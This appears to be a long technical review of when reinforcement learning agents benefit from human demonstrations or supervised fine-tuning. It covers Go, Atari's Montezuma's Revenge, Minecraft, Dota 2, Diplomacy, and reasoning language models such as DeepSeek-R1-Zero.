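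The argument combines two claims, and the Go results support the first much better than the second. The first is that a system has to learn from its own experience to go far beyond people. AlphaGo Zero supports this, and so does AlphaGo Master, which began with human data and became superhuman through self-play. The second is that starting from human knowledge holds a system back even after it begins to learn from experience. The only direct evidence for this from Go is AlphaGo Master's loss to AlphaGo Zero, and that evidence is weak because the loss has many other possible causes.

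AlphaZero shows that learning from scratch also works beyond Go. Trained without human games, it beat Stockfish at chess, with 28 wins and 72 draws, and the leading program Elmo at shogi (Japanese chess), with 90 wins, 8 losses and 2 draws. It also learned to play the 12 most common human chess openings on its own. But Stockfish and Elmo relied on evaluation rules that people had designed and tuned, so these matches compare learning with hand-built knowledge rather than two learners with different starting points.

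The best reply to the broader argument is that board games are unusually easy to practice. AlphaGo Zero had no human games, but it had a perfect simulator. Silver and colleagues gave it the exact rules, the set of legal moves, a way to score any finished game, and the fact that a rotated or reflected board is equivalent to the original. Human scoring rules don't give a clear result when a game stops before the players have settled their territories, so the researchers trained the program with a different set of rules that a computer can always apply. The program could then play 29 million games in 40 days, far more trials than most scientific research could run.

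StarCraft II also has definite rules and a clear winner, so exact rules and games that take little compute to play can't be the whole explanation. Nor did AlphaGo Zero succeed simply by training on more data. Its three-day run used 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, or about 1.4 billion positions, while AlphaStar without human data made little progress in 10 billion steps. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations to choose each move in its training games. That search is probably the important difference. Unlike AlphaStar, a Go program can see the whole board, choose among a few hundred moves and check where each one leads, so it can improve on its own policy at every turn.

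A world model could in principle provide this kind of lookahead outside board games, but it would have to learn the rules that AlphaGo Zero was given. Its mistakes would matter because a search picks the action with the best predicted result, and so tends to favor actions whose results the model overestimates. Q-learning from recordings similarly spreads overestimated values. Real trials could correct these errors, but only as fast as a system can carry them out.

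## Tasks attempted both with and without human data

When a learner fails without human data, the task may require that data, or the algorithm may explore badly. A single experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but later work sometimes can, because if another algorithm succeeds without demonstrations, the task never required them.

### Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to get down a ladder and a rope, down another ladder, over a moving skull and up a third ladder to reach the first key. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD) scored 4,638 points, while its baseline, trained without demonstrations, scored almost nothing.

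As in Uchendu and colleagues' method, the agent in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) uses human play only for starting positions and does not imitate it. Salimans and Chen recorded one game, using a tool that let them rewind and correct their mistakes, and scored 71,500 points. Their agent began training near the end of this recording, where it needed only a few correct actions to earn a reward. They moved the starting point earlier whenever at least 20% of the agent's attempts scored at least as many points as the rest of the recording. On a simple problem with N steps and two actions per step, this reduced the training time from roughly 2^N to roughly N².

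The agent scored 74,500. It picked up diamonds that the demonstrators had missed, and it used a key that reappears after a while, a feature Salimans and Chen hadn't known about. So the agent wasn't limited to the recorded route. But the result is little evidence of how far it could have gone, because expert players score more than ten times as much as the recording, and training was designed to end once the agent could match the recording from the start of the game.

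The agent was also fragile. It averaged only about 10,000 points with "sticky actions", a common test for Atari agents in which the game repeats the previous action 25% of the time, so that a memorized sequence of moves no longer works. Salimans and Chen couldn't get the method to work on Pitfall or Gravitar. They also couldn't check how consistent it was, because one run took 128 graphics processors two weeks.

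Go-Explore, a family of algorithms developed mostly at Uber, replaced the human recording with the program's own recordings. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes how the program keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. The program picks one, restores the game to exactly that moment, takes up to 100 random actions and saves anything new. To decide what counts as new, it shrinks the screen to a coarse gray image and treats similar images as the same place. The archive prevents a common failure, in which a learner reaches a promising area, wanders off and can't find its way back.

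The program then trains a policy on its best sequences with a modified version of Salimans and Chen's method. An earlier paper, *Go-Explore* (2019), says the only difference at this stage is that the program supplies the demonstrations instead of people, which makes this an unusually direct replacement of human data. With sticky actions, the resulting policies averaged 43,791 points, more than four times the score of Salimans and Chen's agent. Some of that gain may come from learning from ten recordings instead of one. On Pitfall, where DQfD had averaged 57 points with demonstrations, Go-Explore averaged 6,954, slightly above the average human score of 6,463.

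*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) describes a DeepMind agent that needed neither recordings nor saved states. The agent got an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, judged both within the current game and over its whole training. It learned 32 policies that weighted this reward differently, and a rule for choosing among them. It was the first reinforcement learning agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set. On Montezuma's Revenge it scored 9,352, about twice the average human score, while a related agent without the extra reward scored 3,000. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of a game and searches with it, scored zero, so AlphaZero's style of search apparently isn't enough when almost every attempt earns no points.

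| Learner | Human play | Other help | Score | Score with sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salimans and Chen's agent | One recording | Restarts from recorded states | 74,500 | about 10,000 |
| Agent57 | None | Novelty rewards | 9,352 | – |
| MEME | None | Novelty rewards | 12,437 | 9,429 |
| Go-Explore | None | Saved states | – | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore | None | Hand-chosen features | – | 97,728 |
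| Go-Explore | None | Saved states and hand-chosen features | – | 1,731,645 |

Agent57's success took about 90 billion frames of training, or 48 years of play at the game's normal speed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), which introduces its successor MEME, reports that after a billion frames of Montezuma's Revenge, Agent57 had about 200 points and MEME had 12,437. An experimenter with a budget of a billion frames would have concluded in 2020 that novelty rewards couldn't replace demonstrations in this game, and would have reached the opposite conclusion in 2022.

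The highest-scoring runs in the table used no human play but did use human knowledge. Ecoffet and colleagues wrote small programs that read the agent's room, position, level and keys from the screen, and Go-Explore used these features instead of coarse images to decide which places were new. Its average score rose about 40-fold, to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. A version that used the same features but had to play its way back to each place instead of restoring saved states averaged 97,728. Giving the program hand-chosen features improved scores far more here than giving it human demonstrations.

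Search has continued to improve. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) runs a group of game copies in parallel, each taking short bursts of random actions. When the player dies in one copy, the program replaces that copy with a duplicate of the surviving copy that has the most points or, if several are tied, the one in the least familiar situation. As in Go-Explore, the best action sequences then serve as demonstrations for training a policy. Mhammedi and Cohan report the best results so far on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Venture among methods without game-specific knowledge. The method also solved simulated robot-hand tasks from camera images, with sparse rewards and no human demonstrations, which they believe no earlier method had done.

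Montezuma's Revenge therefore never required human demonstrations, although most algorithms of 2017 did badly without them. But the strongest replacements for demonstrations restore saved states, which is easy in a simulator and, as Mhammedi and Cohan acknowledge, often impractical on physical systems. Novelty rewards work without saved states but take a great many attempts.

### Minecraft diamonds

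To find a diamond in the video game Minecraft, a player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, make a stone pickaxe to mine iron, and so on. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, set out to train a model to do this using online videos. The videos don't show which keys the players pressed, so the researchers first trained a network to infer each action from the surrounding frames, using a small set of games with recorded key presses. They used this network to label a huge collection of videos, trained a policy to imitate the labeled play, and then improved the policy with reinforcement learning.

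The agent used a mouse and keyboard, choosing an action 20 times per second. Making diamond tools can take a skilled person more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. Baker and colleagues describe the hardest tasks as "impossible to learn from scratch via reinforcement learning", and their agent without human data never learned to collect wood reliably. The agent that was first trained on human play, then rewarded for each new item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, made the pickaxe in 2.5% of its ten-minute games.

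As in AlphaStar, starting from human play wasn't enough by itself. Without an ongoing penalty for drifting from the policy trained on human play, the Minecraft agent got no further than a crafting table, one of the first items. Baker and colleagues think that while learning to chop wood, it forgot skills it would have needed later.

The next year, an algorithm called DreamerV3 found diamonds without any human data. It learns a world model from its own play and trains its policy on sequences that the model predicts. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), later published in *Nature*, calls it the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch. DreamerV3 and Baker and colleagues' agent faced quite different versions of the task, so this result does not directly refute theirs.

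DreamerV3 chose from a short list of actions and could craft an item with a single action, whereas Baker and colleagues' agent had to move items around a menu with the mouse. DreamerV3 also received a list of what it was carrying, along with the screen image. Its goal was one diamond, while Baker and colleagues' agent aimed for a diamond pickaxe, which requires three.

The most important difference is probably that blocks broke faster for DreamerV3. In the normal game, breaking a log by hand means holding down a button for three seconds, or 60 consecutive choices at 20 per second. If a random policy presses the button half the time, it will hold it that long about once in 10¹⁸ tries. A policy that copies human play and holds the button down with 99% probability at each step will succeed 55% of the time. Faster breaking removes most of this difficulty, which is the kind that demonstrations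 help with.

Better learning clearly mattered as well as the simplifications, because the other algorithms that DreamerV3's developers tried in the same environment never found a diamond. DreamerV3 shows that a program can learn to reach diamonds without watching people if it has convenient controls and a reward for each milestone, but reinforcement learning from scratch might still fail with the mouse and keyboard that Baker and colleagues used.

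Dreamer 4 went back to human data. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes it as the first agent to obtain diamonds without interacting with the game during training. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Dreamer 4 learned its world model from 2,500 hours of human play with recorded mouse and keyboard actions. Its policy first imitated people, then improved through reinforcement learning inside the world model. It outperformed Baker and colleagues' offline agent with a hundredth of the data, though it found diamonds in fewer than 1% of its games.

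Human data serves a different purpose in Dreamer 4. The agent never acts in the real game during training, so recordings are its only evidence about how Minecraft works, whereas DreamerV3 could get that evidence from its own play. A developer who can't let an agent learn by trial and error may need recordings for this reason alone, even with a perfect exploration method. Recordings can provide this evidence without showing good play, but they must show what happens in the situations the policy will reach. If nobody in the videos ever enters a certain kind of cave, the model has no reliable basis for predicting what is inside.

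None of the three agents learned to find diamonds with a mouse and keyboard without human data. The Minecraft results are therefore weaker evidence that human data is unnecessary than the Montezuma's Revenge results are.

### Human knowledge in OpenAI Five

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that started from random weights, trained through self-play without recordings of human games, and beat the reigning world champions. People who doubt that complex games require demonstrations often cite it alongside AlphaStar, because Dota 2 and AlphaStar's game, StarCraft II, are similarly long and complicated.

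But OpenAI's developers supplied human knowledge in other ways. They rewarded the program for things that experienced players know to be useful, such as earning gold, killing enemy heroes and destroying towers. A program rewarded only for winning has to learn the value of gold from the outcomes of games that last tens of thousands of frames. The developers also wrote rules that set the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities, and they limited play to 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes.

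A reward for gold leaves the program to work out how to earn the gold, so it may restrict the program's methods less than a demonstration would. But a reward can still mislead, as in Ecoffet and colleagues' example of a robot that gets a reward for moving closer to a coffee machine and ends up in a dead end, because the real route first leads away from the machine. A badly chosen reward could hold a system back much as a bad demonstration could.

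OpenAI Five shows that recorded human play isn't the only practical way to start learning a game of this type. The AlphaStar agent trained without human data had no comparable help.

### Diplomacy

In Montezuma's Revenge, better search could replace human play because the game's rules determine which actions score points. In the board game Diplomacy, an action's value also depends on what the other players expect.

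In Diplomacy, seven players compete for a majority of 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. All units are equally strong, so a player often needs support from someone else's unit to take a defended province. Players write their orders in secret, and all orders take effect at once. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) notes that the game is designed so that nobody can win without help from other players. In the no-press version, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves. A player might support a neighbor's attack to propose an alliance, but this works only if the neighbor understands the gesture.

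The first successful neural networks for Diplomacy relied on human data. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a policy to imitate more than 150,000 human games, then used it to start reinforcement learning through self-play. The policy beat popular rule-based programs both before and after reinforcement learning.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) introduced DORA, which learned only by playing against itself. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it became superhuman without human data or extra rewards. This is strong evidence that the huge number of possible orders doesn't make demonstrations necessary.

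The results with seven players were very different. A single DORA agent did no better than average among agents that had learned from human games, but a single one of those agents lost by a wide margin among DORA agents. Each type of agent had probably learned conventions that worked among its own kind, since the second result would be surprising if DORA were simply weak. The researchers conclude that self-play from scratch may not be enough for superhuman play in Diplomacy, and that the game may have many stable ways of playing, some very unlike human habits.

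Game theory explains why the number of players matters. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a strategy from any equilibrium (a set of strategies that no player can improve on alone) guarantees at least a certain average result against every opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, choosing each option with equal probability breaks even on average against anyone. A program that finds such a strategy through self-play can safely use it against people it has never observed. This guarantee does not hold with seven players, or whenever players gain by cooperating, because a strategy that works very well when everyone follows the same equilibrium can do poorly when the others follow a different one.

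A small example shows why more computing power doesn't help. Two allies each choose to attack province A or B. Each earns 1 point if they choose the same province and 0 otherwise. Suppose people choose A 90% of the time. A program that learns by playing with a copy of itself is equally likely to settle on A or B, because either earns full points when the copy chooses it too. If it settles on B, it earns 1 point per game with its copy but an average of 0.1 with people. Further self-play only reinforces that choice. Searching the rules can't reveal that people prefer A, because A and B are interchangeable under the rules.

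### Training that stays close to human play

A standing penalty can solve this problem. Suppose the penalty ties both copies to an imitation policy that chooses A 90% of the time. The formula from the warehouse example still gives each copy's best policy, but the reward now depends on what the other copy does. With β at 0.5, the only stable result is that both copies choose A about 98% of the time, so the program follows the human convention more consistently than people do. With β at 0.1, the penalty is too weak to rule out B, and two copies that have already settled on B will stay there.

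In the lock task, a strong penalty hurt the learner by keeping it from a sequence worth twice as much. Here, the penalty rules out only an alternative that is no better than A when the learner is paired with copies of itself, and much worse when it is paired with people. The same penalty can therefore cap performance in one task and be necessary in another.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) applies this idea to the full game. Its agent, Diplodocus, learns through self-play but is penalized, both in training and when it plans its moves, for departing from a policy trained on human games. The paper describes earlier research in which adding a similar penalty to a method for finding equilibria produced a policy that predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation did and played much better.

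Diplodocus then played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, who ranged from beginners to experts. Two versions took part, differing in how strongly the penalty tied them to human play. Both averaged higher scores than every other participant who had played more than two games. They ranked first and third in an Elo-style rating.

The tournament is good evidence that an agent can stay close to human play and still play better than most people. It isn't a controlled test of the human data, because Diplodocus and DORA also differ in other ways and the DORA experiments used agents trained on human games in place of people. The argument that human data is needed rests on both DORA's lopsided results and the theory, which predicts this kind of mismatch.

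### Two kinds of need

Montezuma's Revenge and Diplomacy show that a learner can need human data for two different reasons. In Montezuma's Revenge, the game itself determines which sequences of actions are good. A demonstration saves the learner from having to search for a good sequence, but a better search method or a larger search budget can also find one. The same is probably true of mouse-and-keyboard Minecraft and two-player StarCraft II, although nobody appears to have shown that search can replace demonstrations in either game at the level that human-initialized agents reached.

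A program learning to play Diplomacy with people needs to know which conventions they follow. It can't learn this from more search, but it can learn it from recordings or by playing with people. In the example with two provinces, a program that had settled on B could play 20 games with people, earn about 2 points, and conclude that it should try A. Learning the conventions of a seven-player game this way would take far more games, and people play slowly. Recordings are valuable mainly because they contain thousands of games that people have already played.

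This need also lasts only as long as the learner faces people who play that way. Human conventions were a serious handicap among DORA agents. If human players changed their habits, perhaps after studying a strong program, old recordings would become less useful and might mislead the learner.

An experimenter could distinguish the two needs by giving the learner without human data much more training and measuring how well it performs both with copies of itself and with people. If it gradually catches up with the human-initialized learner in both settings, the human data was reducing the amount of search needed. If it keeps improving with its copies but not with people, it lacks knowledge of what people do.

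## Language models: reinforcement learning with and without a supervised start

No language model starts from zero the way AlphaGo Zero did. Before any reinforcement learning, developers train a base model to predict huge amounts of text, most of it written by people, including solved problems, proofs and arguments. Researchers call a language model "zero" when it goes into reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning on worked examples. Experiments on such models can show what worked examples add to a base model or take away from it, but not how a model would do without human data.

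The best-known case is a pair of models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* that September, describes how both were trained from the same base model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning, while DeepSeek-R1 first learned from a few thousand worked examples.

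### How R1-Zero learned to reason

The reinforcement learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares a model's answers with one another. For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers. An answer earned a reward if its final result was correct and a further reward if it followed the required layout, with the reasoning first and the answer after it. GRPO then scores each answer by

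(its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6 (ignoring the layout reward), and training makes the correct ones more likely. As in the robot experiments, the model learns nothing when every attempt gets the same result.

Guo and colleagues left out worked examples because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the paper, adds that human solutions often omit the steps where the writer checks or reconsiders something.

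R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's responses grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. Guo and colleagues present the sudden spread of "wait" as an "aha moment" in which the model learned to rethink. But "wait" became common only after step 8,000 of training, and at about step 8,200 the developers doubled the maximum response length, which may account for part of the change.

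The starting score of 15.6% matters because a model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, which gives GRPO something to reward from the start of training. The lock's random player, by comparison, had odds of one in 10²⁰. DeepSeek's base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, and *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that these included a great deal of mathematical and coding reasoning and some pages of answers from OpenAI's models. R1-Zero is good evidence that a base model of this kind doesn't need worked examples to become strong at mathematics.

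R1-Zero also had no lasting constraint like the one that kept AlphaStar close to human play. GRPO penalizes the model for diverging from a reference policy, but DeepSeek gave this penalty a weight of only 0.001. It also replaced the reference policy with the current one every 400 steps, so the reference changed as the model did.

### What a few thousand examples changed

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a solution. DeepSeek built R1 to fix this, mainly for commercial reasons, since users prefer reasoning they can follow.

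DeepSeek made the examples for R1 by sampling solutions from R1-Zero and keeping those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. R1 therefore started from R1-Zero's reworded reasoning, so comparing the two models can't test the suspicion that led DeepSeek to train R1-Zero without examples. Testing it would require a run that began with solutions people had written themselves.

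*Deep Research* (2025), a survey of systems that search for information and write reports, explains that human examples are expensive to collect, so developers usually take examples from a stronger model or from successful attempts by the model they are training.

R1's training had four stages, and Guo and colleagues report scores after each one. All figures are percentages.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after the first examples | After reinforcement learning | After 800,000 examples | Final R1 |
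|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (user preference) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

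R1 finished slightly ahead of R1-Zero on AIME, 79.8% to 77.9%, but its intermediate results suggest that the worked examples it was first trained on were not the reason. After those examples and the first round of reinforcement learning, R1 was still behind R1-Zero. It caught up only after DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it on about 800,000 new examples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning that the partly trained R1 had produced.

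Training on the first few thousand examples clearly made the model better at following instructions, raising its score by 25 points. That score then hardly moved during the first round of reinforcement learning. Most of the gain in user preference came either during training on these examples or in the final round, which used rewards modelled on preferences. The examples alone didn't stop the language mixing. In a smaller model that had learned from the same examples, mixing got steadily worse during reinforcement learning unless DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language.

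The examples also improved mathematics surprisingly well, raising the base model's AIME score from about 15.6% to 59.0%. That is about 70% of the improvement R1-Zero made through a long run of reinforcement learning. But the examples drew on what R1-Zero had already learned by exploring during that run.

The fairest test of a cap in this table compares R1-Zero with R1 after its first round of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero was ahead by 4 points on AIME, 5 on science and 14 on CNMO, the Chinese mathematics olympiad, but behind by 13 on programming. A general cap would not explain R1's lead in programming, and R1-Zero's lead in mathematics has other possible causes. R1-Zero's training took 101,000 GPU-hours, while all of R1's took 41,000. R1-Zero could also write longer responses late in training, and R1 was trained with the language reward, which slightly lowered coding scores in DeepSeek's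 test on the smaller model. DeepSeek's results are compatible with a modest cap in mathematics but are far from establishing one.

### New abilities or better odds

If reinforcement learning only makes a base model's existing solutions more frequent, the starting model limits everything that follows. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that this is how current methods work. The argument rests on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Researchers estimate it by drawing n answers, counting the c correct ones and computing

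pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k of the n − c wrong answers) ÷ (ways to choose k of all n answers)

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves one of them 20% of the time and the other 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average score on a single attempt has risen from 11% to 45%. But if each model gets 64 attempts at each problem and only one has to be correct, the base model's average is about 86% and the trained model's is 50%.

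*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* found that, with enough attempts, base models solved more problems than their reinforcement-trained versions. The range of solvable problems often narrowed as training went on. The base models also gave reasonable probability to the trained models' reasoning, which suggests that it was already available before reinforcement learning. Results were similar across six popular algorithms. Distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, did widen the range. On this view, training on worked examples can extend what a model is able to solve in a way that reinforcement learning can't.

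However, a correct final answer after many attempts is weak evidence of ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 blind guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. "Already in the base model" is also hard to define, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. The imitator in the lock example could in principle produce the better sequence, but a probability of two in 10¹¹ is too low to count as an ability. Training depends on whether the model is likely to sample a good solution within the available budget.

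Other researchers dispute this result. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* calls the question debatable and cites *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), which claims that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the same claim for training on a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems.

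Two further findings suggest when each side is right. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) first taught models separate skills through supervised fine-tuning, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combine them. It concludes that reinforcement learning can build the combinations if the model has the component skills, and otherwise only amplifies what the model can already do. The second finding is that the narrowing may come partly from the supervised stage. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments that applied reinforcement learning directly to models partway through their text training. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning tended to concentrate the model on fewer answers, whereas reinforcement learning alone could raise both the single-attempt score and the score over many attempts. If this holds widely, some of the apparent evidence that reinforcement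 learning can't add abilities instead reflects the effects of the supervised start.

The starting model's habits matter as well as its knowledge. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) looks at four of them: checking one's work, backtracking, setting subgoals and reasoning backward from the goal. Models that already did these things gained more from reinforcement learning. After a small amount of fine-tuning on examples of these habits, models that lacked them also made large gains from reinforcement learning, even when the examples reached wrong answers. The examples therefore apparently helped by teaching the model to explore within a single response, not by supplying correct solutions. This fits DeepSeek's complaint that polished human solutions leave out the exploration.

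### When a better imitator is a worse starting point

Most developers choose the fine-tuned model with the highest test score and then train it with reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* examined this practice by training hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU-hours. All the worked examples for fine-tuning came from other reasoning models, and the tests were seven mathematics benchmarks.

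For Meta's Llama 3 8B, the score after supervised fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in the score after reinforcement learning. The two scores generally rose together, but some kinds of supervised training raised the first without a matching gain in the second. Mistral NeMo 12B's score before reinforcement learning kept improving for up to four passes over the same examples, while its final score stopped improving after two. With eight passes, the model scored higher before reinforcement learning than it did with two, but its final score was visibly lower. Training on only the shortest examples also produced quick early gains and weak final results. These examples resemble what the model already writes, so it learns them easily and probably learns less from them.

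A model's pass@64 before reinforcement learning predicted its final score much better than its single-attempt score did. When the researchers varied the number of examples and passes, the rank correlation between pass@64 and the final score was 0.95 for Llama and 0.92 for Mistral, compared with 0.75 and 0.78 for the single-attempt score. When they varied which examples the models saw, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.98, compared with 0.69 and 0.70. This makes sense if reinforcement learning mostly turns occasional successes into regular ones, because pass@64 counts the occasional successes.

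Later studies also found that too many supervised passes do harm. *SignalReasoner* (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics for wireless signals. The last supervised checkpoint was a noticeably worse starting point for reinforcement learning than an earlier one, although the training loss had fallen smoothly from 0.75 to 0.36. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that overtraining can cause the better of two models before reinforcement learning to become the worse one afterward. Outside mathematics, the screen-navigation agents in *GUI Exploration Lab* did best after a single supervised pass.

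Less supervised training is not always better. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared supervised training sets of about 1,000, 102,000 and 889,000 examples, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak performance with each larger set. It also started reinforcement learning from three points in one supervised run, after 215, 1,505 and 3,432 steps. The best time to switch was after supervised learning had stabilized but before the model badly overfitted the examples. Stopping supervised training early did even more harm in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, where models gained little from reinforcement learning until they had about 2,000 supervised steps. The gain then rose sharply and kept growing until about 3,000 steps.

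These results are consistent if new examples add variety, as they probably did for the robots, while repeated passes eventually only make the model more confident. A little repetition still helps. In most of the *Quagmires* experiments, training twice on half the examples worked better than training once on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

### Skipping the supervised stage

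Fewer experiments test what happens with no supervised start at all, and they disagree.

In *Quagmires*, Qwen3-4B, a small base model from Alibaba, gained nothing from a supervised start. Training on more examples considerably raised its score before reinforcement learning but didn't change its final score, and making more passes over the examples lowered the final score. In some cases, models given supervised fine-tuning finished substantially below the base model trained by reinforcement learning alone. This is among the clearest signs that demonstrations can cap reinforcement learning in language models. Qwen3's text training may already have included much of what the examples contained, in which case the supervised stage could only hurt its performance, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

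*Models Can Model, But Can't Bind* (2026) tested models on turning written descriptions of planning problems into code that solves them. Reinforcement learning from eight different supervised checkpoints improved only three of them, and only slightly. The supervised start hindered reinforcement learning on this task, as none of the eight reached the 44.0% that reinforcement learning achieved without it. Complete supervised training with no reinforcement learning scored highest, at 51.2%.

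A supervised start did better, however, in one comparison in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization*, which used Qwen2.5-7B. Reinforcement learning alone stopped improving the model too early, as did methods that mix the two kinds of training. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) studied models that answer questions about images and found that the benefit of a supervised start depends on the model's strength. Stronger models gained more from reinforcement learning. Weak models rarely produced a correct answer to reward, so examples helped them get started. The robots that never completed a task before their first demonstrations had the same problem in a more extreme form.

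*Vela* (2026) deserves more weight than its size suggests, because its supervision comes from what human users did instead of from another model's answers. Its developers gave the same reinforcement learning to a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters and to a version first trained on user behavior. The version trained on user behavior scored 66.2 on the developers' own benchmark, compared with 58.5 for the other, and also led by 7.7 points on a second benchmark. Even after reinforcement learning, the model without user data scored lower than the other version had before it. However, the reinforcement learning for the first benchmark used only 2,000 tasks, so this looks more like evidence of a large head start than of a higher ceiling.

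That objection applies to much of this research. *Quagmires* limited reinforcement learning to three passes through its problems and reported the best result from several runs. *SignalReasoner* stopped its comparisons at 1,400 or 2,000 steps. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) avoids the problem by calculating mathematically what happens after unlimited training. In its simplified learner, a longer supervised start lowers the error that remains at the end of reinforcement learning, though each addition helps less than the last. A supervised start can therefore improve final performance as well as the speed of learning. But the examples in this model point toward the right answer, with some noise. The model does not cover the case where the theory expects a cap, in which the examples leave out a better solution.

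### Whether lost variety explains the caps

Nearly every paper that finds harm from supervised fine-tuning attributes it to a loss of variety in the model's outputs. The usual measure is entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many options and zero when it always makes the same choice. Fine-tuning trains the model to put as much probability as possible on the words of the examples, so entropy falls.

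As in the warehouse example, a model that imitates its demonstrations more confidently tries rare alternatives less often. If overtraining cuts a model's chance of solving a hard problem from 2% to 0.1% per attempt, its chance of solving the problem at least once in 16 attempts drops from 28% to 1.6%. The model's average score may still have gone up, because it has become more reliable on easier problems.

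Some loss of variety is the price of being right more often. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) works out how much, using models fine-tuned to play games. In a position with n legal moves and one good one, a model that picks the good move with probability a can have an entropy of at most

h(a) + (1 − a) × log₂(n − 1)

where h(a) is the entropy of a yes-or-no choice with probability a. With 20 legal moves and 60% accuracy, the limit is 2.67 bits. A model that puts the other 40% on a single wrong move has only 0.97 bits and is no more accurate. Most of the fine-tuned models fell well below the limit, and they did so in the first few passes, before their accuracy had improved much. So most of this loss buys nothing, and in principle a developer could avoid it.

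The drop also persists into reinforcement learning. *E3-TIR* (2026) found that tool-using models with a supervised start did well early, then stalled. Their entropy fell sharply, and their solutions fell into fewer distinct groups than those of models that had skipped the supervised stage. *POPE* (2026) found that entropy stayed low on hard problems after a supervised start, even though the supervised examples were mostly the model's own successful reasoning. When the model was instead given the opening of a correct solution and trained with reinforcement learning to complete it, it solved more of the hard problems than it did after a supervised start. This method resembles Uchendu and colleagues' use of a guide policy.

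Better evidence comes from studies that try to preserve variety during supervised training and then measure results after reinforcement learning. *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) added a term to supervised training that rewards entropy at points where several continuations are reasonable. After reinforcement learning, the average over eight mathematics benchmarks was 2.06 points higher for a small Llama model and 1.20 points higher for a Qwen model. *PriFT* (2026), which uses the base model's own preferences to guide fine-tuning, finished 4.98 points above the best alternative on Qwen3-8B. One of the alternatives beat ordinary fine-tuning before reinforcement learning but then gained less from reinforcement learning. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that several earlier studies favored skipping the supervised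 stage. When its method preserved entropy, supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reached a higher ceiling than methods that blend the two.

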